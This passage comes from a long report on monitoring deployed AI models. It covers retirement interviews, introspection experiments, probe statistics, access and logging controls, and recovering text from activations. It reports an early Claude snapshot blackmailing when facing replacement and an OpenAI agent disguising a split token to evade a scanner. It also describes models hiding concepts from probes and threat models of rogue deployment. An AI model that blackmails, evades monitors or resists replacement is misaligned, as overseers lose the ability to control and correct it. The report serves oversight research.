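A replay years later is possible only if someone has kept the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of the models it has released and those it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The commitment doesn't mention versions saved partway through training, so it may not cover the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22 percent of runs. Anthropic could have kept that snapshot anyway. The commitment also doesn't mention the software that splits text into tokens and runs the model, which a replay needs too.

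Anthropic made these commitments partly because, in tests, some Claude models had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It also noted that retirement deprives users of models they value and makes it harder for researchers to compare old models with new ones. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

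*Model weight preservation*, an essay in a newsletter about digital minds, calls the promise a good precedent but doubts its value as a direct intervention, partly on philosophical grounds. The value of stored weights for replay is easier to establish, because the weights only need to still run.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026. Anthropic retired at least six more models between February and August, including Claude Haiku 3.5, a variant of which was the target in the auditing game. It has scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the emotion study, for 30 November 2026. The company says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, Anthropic's own researchers can return to those experiments, but outsiders normally can't even prompt a retired model through the company's API. Claude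 Opus 3 is an exception, available there by request.

### What an interview adds

Anthropic has promised to interview each model before retiring it. It asks the model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, without promising to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

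Claude Opus 3 said in its interview that it was at peace with its retirement, and it asked for a way to share its "musings". Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months, after reviewing but not editing them.

An interview is a new run that uses the same weights as the model's earlier runs but has none of their activations, so the model can't look back at what it represented in them. Anthropic told Opus 3 about its deployment and how users had responded, and the model's reflections on both drew on that information and on its training. Anthropic could hold the same interview after the retirement, as long as it keeps the weights.

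Anthropic acknowledges that the context can also bias the answers, as can the model's confidence that the interview is legitimate and its trust in the company. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi gives a similar warning about Anthropic's assessments of model welfare, and reports that one model, Mythos Preview, told the company's welfare team that these assessments could not be trusted.

Differences between models are also hard to interpret. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models express much more aversion to retirement than newer ones. She suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. But the company has said it addresses shutdown avoidance partly by training models to relate to such situations more positively, which could produce the same pattern. Interviews alone can't distinguish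 between these explanations.

### Can a model report its own activations?

An interview would be more informative if the model could read its own activations and describe them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025. He told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials, he added a vector representing a concept to the activations while the model read the question and wrote its answer. When the vector represented text in capital letters, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

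At the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything. The successful reports came before the model had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so the model must have used information in its activations.

One of the injected concepts was "shutdown", and when it was injected the model claimed to have an emotional response. Lindsey warns that such details may be made up, since the experiment can only verify that the model detected an injection and named the right concept. An interviewer can verify even less of what a retiring model says about its feelings, because there is no known injected concept to compare the answer with.

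Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using two large open-weight models and 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 3.6 to 53.9 percent of injections and named the right concept in 1.3 to 13.9 percent. Llama 3.1 405B detected up to 31.7 percent and correctly named up to 12.9 percent. These rates leave out garbled and off-topic answers. Claude's 20 percent is comparable to Qwen's 13.9 percent, not its 53.9, because Lindsey counted only trials where the model both detected and named the concept.

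Neither model made a false claim in the control trials, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama had 50. Qwen's result is compatible with an underlying false-claim rate of up to about 10 percent.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, whatever Lederman and Mahowald had injected. This suggests that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers. Some of the correct answers may therefore come from the injected vector making the model more likely to produce the word, as steering normally does.

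Injection also makes models more likely to say yes to strange questions. At one layer and strength where detection worked well, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often to the question about injected thoughts, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect in Qwen, though it may in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, injection raised the probability of "yes" as much for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater as for the question about injected thoughts.

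In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without changing its activations directly. Four open-weight models often mistook these for injections, even when explicitly told how to tell the two apart. The models may simply be detecting that their state is unusual. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large could also pass the original test without understanding its own state. Lindsey himself suggests such an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism in the 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, but he notes that the models detected some concepts better than others, so the detector may respond only to certain kinds of anomaly.

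Two interviewers could get quite different answers from the same model if they word the question or introduce the subject differently. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can detect injections made earlier in a conversation. Giving Llama 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, but the same kind of document helped a Qwen model.

These experiments suggest a more useful kind of interview, in which the observer replays a recorded run and adds a question at the end. The model can then draw on the keys and values from that run. Lindsey found some evidence that models use such information. When he put the unrelated word "bread" into a model's answer, the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own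 behaviour depended on its earlier activations as well as the text, so someone who alters those activations can make the account false.

Even then, the observer should read the activations behind the answer. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which the models denied detecting an injection. They converted the activations at middle layers into scores for "yes" and "no", and found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Later layers suppressed this signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly found that models use separate circuits in different layers to detect an injected concept and to name it. An interviewer with only the written answers would have missed the signal in the middle layers. Anthropic keeps the interview transcripts and the weights, so if the transcripts include the full context, its researchers could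 still look for such signals long after a model has retired.

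## How much can a short observation window establish?

Before withdrawing a model, an operator can watch its activations for an hour or a week. That window might cover thousands of conversations that never mention a shutdown, or a single run entirely about one. The conclusions an observer can draw depend on the number of separate runs, how rare the behaviour is, how much text the observer can interpret, and whether the relevant situation comes up.

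### Rare behaviour in a small sample

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a window of 1,000 conversations has a 9.5 percent chance of including a case. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 conversations.

An observer who sees no cases can use the same formula to set an upper limit on the rate p. The highest plausible rate is the one that would produce no cases only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

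| Conversations observed, with no cases | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would have appeared | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

With a limit of 0.3 percent, a service with a million conversations a day could still have 3,000 cases a day. The limit holds only if the observer recognises every case. If a probe detects only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(s·n), which is 4/n for a probe that misses a quarter of cases.

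It is tempting to count tokens instead of conversations, because even a short window contains millions of them. But tokens from one run are not independent. They share a prompt and a subject, and attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones. If there are k runs of m tokens each, and the readings within a run have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

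independent readings. With 100 runs of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 1,000. And if the question is how many runs contain the behaviour, the sample size is simply 100. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, handle this problem by averaging the readings over each sentence a model writes. They then estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole sentences and concepts, not tokens.

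Runs can depend on each other too. A thousand runs from one customer's template show very little about how the model behaves with other prompts.

### False alarms about rare events

Suppose that 100 of a million messages are bad, and that a probe detects 90 percent of bad messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It finds 90 of the bad messages but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts, or about 8 percent, are real. In general, if π is the share of bad messages, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

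s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π))

In a laboratory test where half the messages are bad, 99.9 percent of the same probe's alerts would be correct. The probe works just as well in live use, but far more of the messages are harmless, so a larger share of its alerts are false. For half of the live alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

A short window makes this harder to manage. If it covers 10,000 of these messages, the operator should expect one bad message and ten false alarms. There is also a 37 percent chance that the window contains no bad messages, in which case the monitor would probably still raise false alarms.

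A second check helps a lot, which is why Google and Anthropic use cascades. If a slower classifier keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and rejects 95 percent of the false ones, 81 real and about 50 false alerts remain, so about 62 percent of the remaining alerts are real. This calculation assumes that the probe and the classifier don't misclassify the same messages.

### The cost of reading every token

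A natural language autoencoder produces about 500 tokens of explanation per activation, so explaining one layer of a 100,000-token transcript would take 50 million tokens, or about 14 hours at 1,000 tokens per second. A person or another language model would then have to read a text 500 times as long as the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at transcripts of about 10,000 tokens.

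A linear probe on OPT-13B, the older model from the earlier examples, needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, or about a billion for the whole 100,000-token transcript. Generating just one token of an explanation with a model of that size takes more computation, about 26 billion operations at two per weight.

This is why the choice of tokens matters so much for a verbalizer. If the relevant passage makes up a share q of the text, the observer must sample about 3/q tokens at random to have a 95 percent chance of including one from it. If the passage makes up 1 percent of the text, the observer needs about 300 tokens, for which the verbalizer writes about 150,000 tokens of explanation. For a ten-token passage in a transcript of 100,000 tokens, the observer needs about 30,000 tokens and the verbalizer writes about 15 million tokens of explanation.

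An observer can do better by verbalizing only the tokens that a probe flags and their neighbours. Points where the model commits to something, such as the start of an answer or a tool call, are also worth reading. In the test where Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's wrong result, the explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive. In their auditing game, explanations mentioned reward-model bias most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

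Tokens chosen for their high scores can't show how common something is, so an observer who wants a rate also needs a random sample.

### How much of the run must an observer see?

Some properties can be detected very early. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open-weight reasoning models harmful requests and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be safe. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the safety of an answer up to 50 sentences away. On one set of requests, it reached an F1 score of 69 out of 100, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano, which read the reasoning as text. F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of cases found. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that a signal of whether a solution will be correct appears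 within the first few tokens of reasoning and remains stable.

Monitors can do much worse when they see only the beginning of an agent's record, because a single risky step can look ordinary until its consequences appear. *HINTBench* (2026) tested how well monitors recognise agents that do something risky without any attacker involved. The best monitor had an F1 score of 80.34 on complete records but only 64.43 when the unsafe records stopped just after the first risky action. It also strongly tended to judge these partial records safe.

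An observer who starts watching near the end of a model's reasoning could miss signs of misalignment that appeared earlier. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) examined models that do some of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. In one pattern, signs of misaligned reasoning were strongest at the start and faded as the model settled on a harmless answer.

Even a fixed fact about the prompt becomes harder to read from a model's internals as the model writes its answer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that, on film reviews, a linear probe for Gemma 3 4B was right 85.5 percent of the time when it read the prompt, but 77.1 percent at the 20th token of the answer.

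Thresholds can also become unreliable over a long conversation. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) supplied the same sentence as a model's reply at every turn and scored it with probes for properties such as deception. The scores drifted by tens of points on a 100-point scale over a session. A threshold that works in the first few turns may therefore be useless by the time somebody announces a shutdown. The observer needs to set the threshold using examples from equally late in long runs.

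### A quiet window and an untested disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if a certain situation arises. A model's activations mostly reflect the text it is currently processing, as the emotion readings in the shutdown tests did. A model could be disposed to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, but its activations might not show this while it is correcting a spreadsheet.

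A short observation window with no blackmail may establish little. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations mention the model's replacement. A window of 1,000 conversations then contains about ten that do, and the other 990 don't help estimate how often the model blackmails when its replacement comes up. If none of the ten involves blackmail, the true rate in such conversations could still be as high as 26 percent. The early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22 percent of runs in its replacement scenario, so this window could not rule out a model that blackmails as often.

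Watching the same kind of traffic for a week wouldn't help either if the trigger is something that users almost never write. The observer has to create the triggering situation, which introduces a different problem.

### Announcing the shutdown changes the reading

Telling a model that it will soon be shut down makes it harder to measure how it represents its own shutdown, because the model computes its later activations partly from the words of the announcement. A strong "shutdown" reading afterwards might only show that the word "shutdown" was in the context.

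An experiment with a different announcement shows roughly how large such effects can be. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then compared runs with and without a statement in the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation.

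| Prompts | Answers with the sign, no statement | Answers with the sign, with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| AgentHarm (agent tasks) | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The statement almost completely determined the result on HarmBench but hardly mattered in the agentic scenarios, so an observer can't correct for an announcement by subtracting a fixed amount. The sign is also a trained response, and the model may have been applying its rule to what the prompt stated without recognizing anything itself. The experiment didn't involve shutdowns, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

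Asking the model a question has a similar effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation without being asked in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have recognised more evaluations without mentioning them. Alternatively, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out for such questions in general, a model may connect the clues only when asked.

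An observer can avoid part of this problem by reading activations at the tokens before the announcement or question, since later text can't change them. For the tokens afterwards, the observer can replay the conversation with a shutdown notice, with an equally dramatic notice about something else, and with no notice. If only the shutdown notice raises the probe's reading, the probe is at least responding to more than drama. This comparison still measures the model's response to a notice, not what the model represented before anyone told it.

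### Can a model change its own readings?

All of this assumes that the model isn't changing its activations to mislead the observer. Models have some control over their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The word's concept vector was more active when the models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, but it was above its normal level in both cases. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had similar effects to a direct instruction.

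Kowalski and colleagues extended this experiment to 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion weights. All of them could strengthen a concept on request, and most could bring it back down to about the level it had without the instruction. Nearly all could also follow a request to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. None could restrict the change to a particular layer. Larger models were not generally better, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score.

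The researchers then tested whether monitors could detect that a concept was involved. They set linear probes to raise false alarms in 1 percent of trials without an instruction. The probes flagged nearly all the "think about" trials in seven of nine models, but only 5 to 21 percent of the "do not think about" trials. A natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B mentioned the concept in 32 percent of "think about" trials and in none of 500 "do not think about" trials.

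Kowalski and colleagues conclude that models can hide a suppressed concept from monitors. But the sentence used in the test had nothing to do with the concept, so a model told not to think about bread could have done just that, leaving the monitors nothing to detect. A dangerous model would have to keep using a concept, such as a plan to deceive, while hiding it. The researchers acknowledge that their concepts were simple and harmless, and that anyone who read the prompt would see the instruction to suppress them.

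Baldelli and colleagues came closer to the dangerous case. They supplied sentences that a probe flags, such as deceptive answers, as the model's replies and showed the model its probe score after every turn. They told the model to raise or lower the score. They tested eight open-weight models with six probes, and no model lowered its scores on average when told to. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, could raise its scores by about one point out of 100.

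When scores had no obvious meaning, three of ten models could shift them somewhat while writing a fixed sentence, but the largest effect was 1.8 points after 30 turns. When models could choose their own sentences, one moved its scores by 24 points. Other models wrote sentences for it that worked about as well, so it had only learned which sentences score well and needed no special access to its own activations. A model that changes its text is therefore a greater concern for an observer than one that writes the same text with altered activations.

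These results are reassuring about models with 9 to 32 billion weights that get a few dozen turns of practice. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, and no evidence about models trained to evade probes. Kowalski and colleagues also found that control increased during the ordinary training of two Olmo models, although nobody was training for it, and they recommend measuring it in every new generation of models.

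### Good and bad uses of a short window

A short window works best when the observer already has a specific suspicion and a tested probe. Suppose an agent has just read emails about its replacement, and past tests suggest a 10 percent chance that it will start planning blackmail. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the example above, an alert would raise that chance to 99 percent. On a random message, where the starting chance is 1 in 10,000, the same alert would raise it to only 8 percent. Both results assume that the probe's error rates hold for the kind of text being read.

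The observer should choose the probe, layer and tokens in advance, because someone who searches a short recording for any signal will usually find one. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes and 22 measures from the Jacobian lens, with readings from 11 positions in each run, to predict whether their model would add the section sign. They also tried verbalizers that answer questions about activations, but none of the methods predicted the sign reliably. Even if all the probes and lens measures were worthless, about 18 of their 352 combinations with the positions would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance.

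The other good use is to save material for a later replay. The saved material should include ordinary runs, because without them no one can tell whether a reading taken just before a shutdown is unusual.

A short observation window is a poor way to certify that something is absent. To claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million runs, an operator would need to observe about three million independent runs without any misbehavior. Those runs would need the same mix of prompts as real use, and the probe would need to detect every instance of misbehavior.

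## Who can see what in a deployed system, and under what controls?

Observing three million runs means processing text that many people wrote to a model, some of it confidential. Probes and replays both need that text, so who can observe a deployed model depends on contracts and permissions as well as technology.

### Access by role

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through its own service or a partner's. The developer's computers process everything, but its employees can't necessarily read it. The table shows what people in different roles can see. It relies mainly on terms published by OpenAI and Anthropic, and on the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what four companies shared with it. "Raw" chain of thought means the full reasoning text, not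 a summary. A dash means these documents don't settle the point.

| Role | Outputs | Token probabilities | Tool-call logs | Raw chain of thought | Classifier or probe scores | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a chat service | Own conversations | — | — | — | — | No | No |
| Business customer | Own traffic | — | Calls to its own tools | — | Alerts, under newer schemes | No | No |
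| Abuse and safety staff, for customers' traffic | Some, mainly flagged content | — | — | — | Classifier results | — | — |
| Safety staff, for OpenAI's own agents | Through a monitor | — | Through a monitor | Through a monitor | Severity ratings | — | — |
| Interpretability researchers | Test runs, and some conversations with users' permission | Test runs | Test runs | Test runs | Test runs | Test runs | Can run the model |
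| Outside evaluator (METR, early 2026) | Own tests | — | Own tests | Yes | — | — | — |
| Regulator | If a law requires it | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Own runs | Own runs | Own runs | Own runs | Own runs, with a probe they build | Own runs | Yes |

A business customer can see the model's calls to the customer's tools because the customer's software carries them out. Interpretability researchers have the deepest access, but mostly to runs they start themselves. The real conversations in Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness came from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can record everything inside it during their own runs, but can't see anyone else's.

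### From an alarm to a stop

Monitoring usually starts with a cascade like Google's or Anthropic's, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes some exchanges to a slower one. People review some of the exchanges that still look suspicious, and the company may block a request, stop a run or take action against a customer.

The second check saves reviewers a lot of work. At the rates in Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a million exchanges would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, checking every escalation would take about 4,600 hours, while checking only the flags would take about 42.

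A model can finish a harmful answer in seconds, so the automated stages have to decide whether to block it before a person can look. People mostly get involved afterward. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a security team that is on call at all hours and combines automated alerts with manual investigation.

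Agents need a different arrangement, because a long task can go wrong without any single step looking wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company used internally for very long tasks. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the complete token.

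OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session before a human reviews it and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. The user set the task, so they probably know best what the model was supposed to do, but they also have a reason to want the task finished.

To test the monitor, OpenAI ran the model again in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. The company gives no detection rate and notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it executed,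 so it did no harm.

The model had stated in its reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner, which is why developers also monitor the chain of thought. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes how GPT-5.4 reads the complete record of each internal agent session, including chains of thought, tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the session's completion, it rates the session's severity, and it alerts safety and security staff to possible problems. Because the review follows the session, it can help an investigation but can't stop that session.

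After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August that it was putting significantly more compute into chain-of-thought monitoring to intervene sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is also watching more closely which tools its agents use and how. OpenAI plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident and expects them to pause the activity if they can't respond quickly enough.

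Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model writes down enough of what it is doing. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. A probe can help because it doesn't depend on written reasoning.

### What METR received for its risk report

An outside evaluator can have more than black-box access to a model without having its weights or activations. For METR's risk report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, the companies' internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. The risk report's executive summary does not list weights or activations among what the companies provided.

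METR examined whether the companies' own agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. An agent's outputs show what it can do but are weak evidence of its motive. Its raw chain of thought can add to that evidence. An evaluator can't find out by prompting the model whether the company's monitoring would catch the agent. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

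An evaluator who can see a model's chains of thought but not its activations would miss signs of suspicion that don't appear in the text, like those in Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluator also couldn't use steering to check whether such a suspicion influences the results.

METR's agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit reports for approval. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, after METR had written it a private report. The companies could redact or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

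The companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so a reader of the report can see that four companies took part but can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

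### Controls on the people who look

The most basic control is role-based permission, which gives people access according to their job. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how this works for the company's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.1. By default, no employee can read retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged a conversation as potentially harmful.

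A stricter system also requires approval from a second person. The reviewer asks for one conversation and gives a reason, a colleague approves or refuses, and the permission expires after a set time. This makes it harder for one curious or dishonest employee to browse conversations, but slows urgent investigations. Anthropic's page does not say whether its reviewers need this kind of approval.

Permissions can't stop an approved reviewer from misusing the access they have, so a company also needs a record of who looked at what. Anthropic says it records all access in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Eligible customers can get access logs of their own.

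The same principle applies to the system under observation, because an agent that can change the files that record its tool calls can remove the evidence of what it did. OpenAI's model had already found ways around a scanner and a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, so a ban on editing logs would be little protection by itself. The records should go to a separate machine where the agent can add entries but can't change old ones.

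One way to make changes detectable is to link the entries. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and even a small change to the text produces a different string. For each new entry, the logging software calculates

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Altering entry 40 changes H₄₀ and every value after it. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all of them, so the operator should regularly copy the latest value to a place where neither the agent nor the reviewers can change it.

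Access to weights needs its own controls. A person who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitors, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and compute its activations on any text. OpenAI said in August that it was further restricting access to its weights. Researchers who study activations don't necessarily need a copy of the weights. A developer could give them an internal service that runs the model and returns the activations they ask for, and could offer the same service to an outside evaluator.

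### How long companies keep conversations

Retention limits reduce the damage that a leak or a dishonest reviewer can do, because neither can expose a conversation that has been deleted. The limits depend on the contract, the model and the feature. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for business customers currently include these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and outputs | Human review by the AI company |
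|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions | — |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | Left out of those logs | No, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Stored under the customer's control | No, with the same exception |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it, with the same exception |
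| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | Allowed for that content |
| Anthropic's most capable models, default | Kept for at least 30 days | By approved reviewers, for instance after a flag |
| Anthropic's most capable models, temporary zero retention | Not retained, for eligible customers | — |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (starting in autumn 2026) | Stored in the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | Not required |

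OpenAI's zero-retention contracts exclude several features, including one for agents that stores data until someone deletes it. OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer after giving written notice. It can apply Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the zero-retention option as a temporary arrangement that Anthropic can change or withdraw, offered to eligible customers for their internal business applications. The option affects only the storage and review of data. Real-time safety classifiers still check all traffic.

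Anthropic may keep scores and flagged content longer than ordinary conversations. *Claude Fable 5's 30-Day Retention*, a post on a site for programmers, claims that Anthropic keeps classifier results even for zero-retention customers and can keep content flagged as a violation for up to two years. Anthropic's page on retention for its most capable models confirms that the company can keep flagged data past the 30 days but gives no upper limit.

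Consent is another control, at least over how companies use the data. OpenAI trains on API customers' data only if they opt in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. But the business customer signs the contract, and the text may come from its employees, patients or clients, who may not know which AI company processes their words or who can review them.

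### Why activations need the same protection as text

Someone with a model's weights and the activations from a conversation may be able to recover its exact text, even though the activations contain only numbers and look anonymous. A company that deletes conversations but keeps their activations for research may therefore still hold the text in recoverable form.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. If r(s, W) is the last layer's activation at the final token of prompt s, with weights W, then

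s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s, W) ≠ r(s′, W)

with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

To prove this, the researchers take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations:

D(W) = |r(s, W) − r(s′, W)|²

The steps in a typical transformer are real-analytic, a kind of smooth function, so D is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights for which D isn't zero. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume, and the researchers show that ordinary training steps don't move the weights onto such a set.

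The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. The researchers therefore collected 100,000 prompts and compared the last-token activations of every pair, which took about five billion comparisons. They found no two prompts with the same activations in any of the six models they tested.

SIPIT, the method for recovering the text, works because the activation at each position depends only on the token there and those before it. Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, and the prompt was "a b". The attacker runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that only "a" produces the recorded activation at the first position. They then try "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches at the second. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of T tokens, this takes at most T·V attempts, whereas trying every possible prompt could take Vᵀ. With a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary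 of 50,000, that is a million attempts instead of about 10⁹⁴. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses the gradient to decide which candidates to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an old, small model. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. SIPIT also recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits.

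Small errors in the activations don't necessarily protect the text. If Δ is the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce at a position, SIPIT still finds the right token as long as the error e satisfies

|e| < Δ/2

If the smallest distance is 0.6, for example, the recorded activation could be off by almost 0.3. Adding enough noise could hide the text, but it might also make a probe's readings useless.

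To use SIPIT, an attacker needs the model's weights, because testing a candidate means running the model, and the activations from one layer at every position. The proof implies that the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. Recovery took about 55 seconds per token on Llama, so recovering 100,000 tokens at that rate would take about two months on one processor. An attacker might save time by trying likely words first, or might train a model to recover the text, as Li and colleagues did in their study of verbalizers, and accept an approximate result.

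Later work mostly supports the main claim but makes it more precise. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions, meaning two prompts with identical activations, at full precision or after rounding the activations to eight bits. Rounding to four bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. This doesn't contradict Nikolaou and colleagues' results with four-bit models, because they rounded the weights, while von Strauss rounded the activations, which can merge two nearby vectors into one.

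He also measured how far apart the activations of two prompts are, relative to the number of tokens in which the prompts differ:

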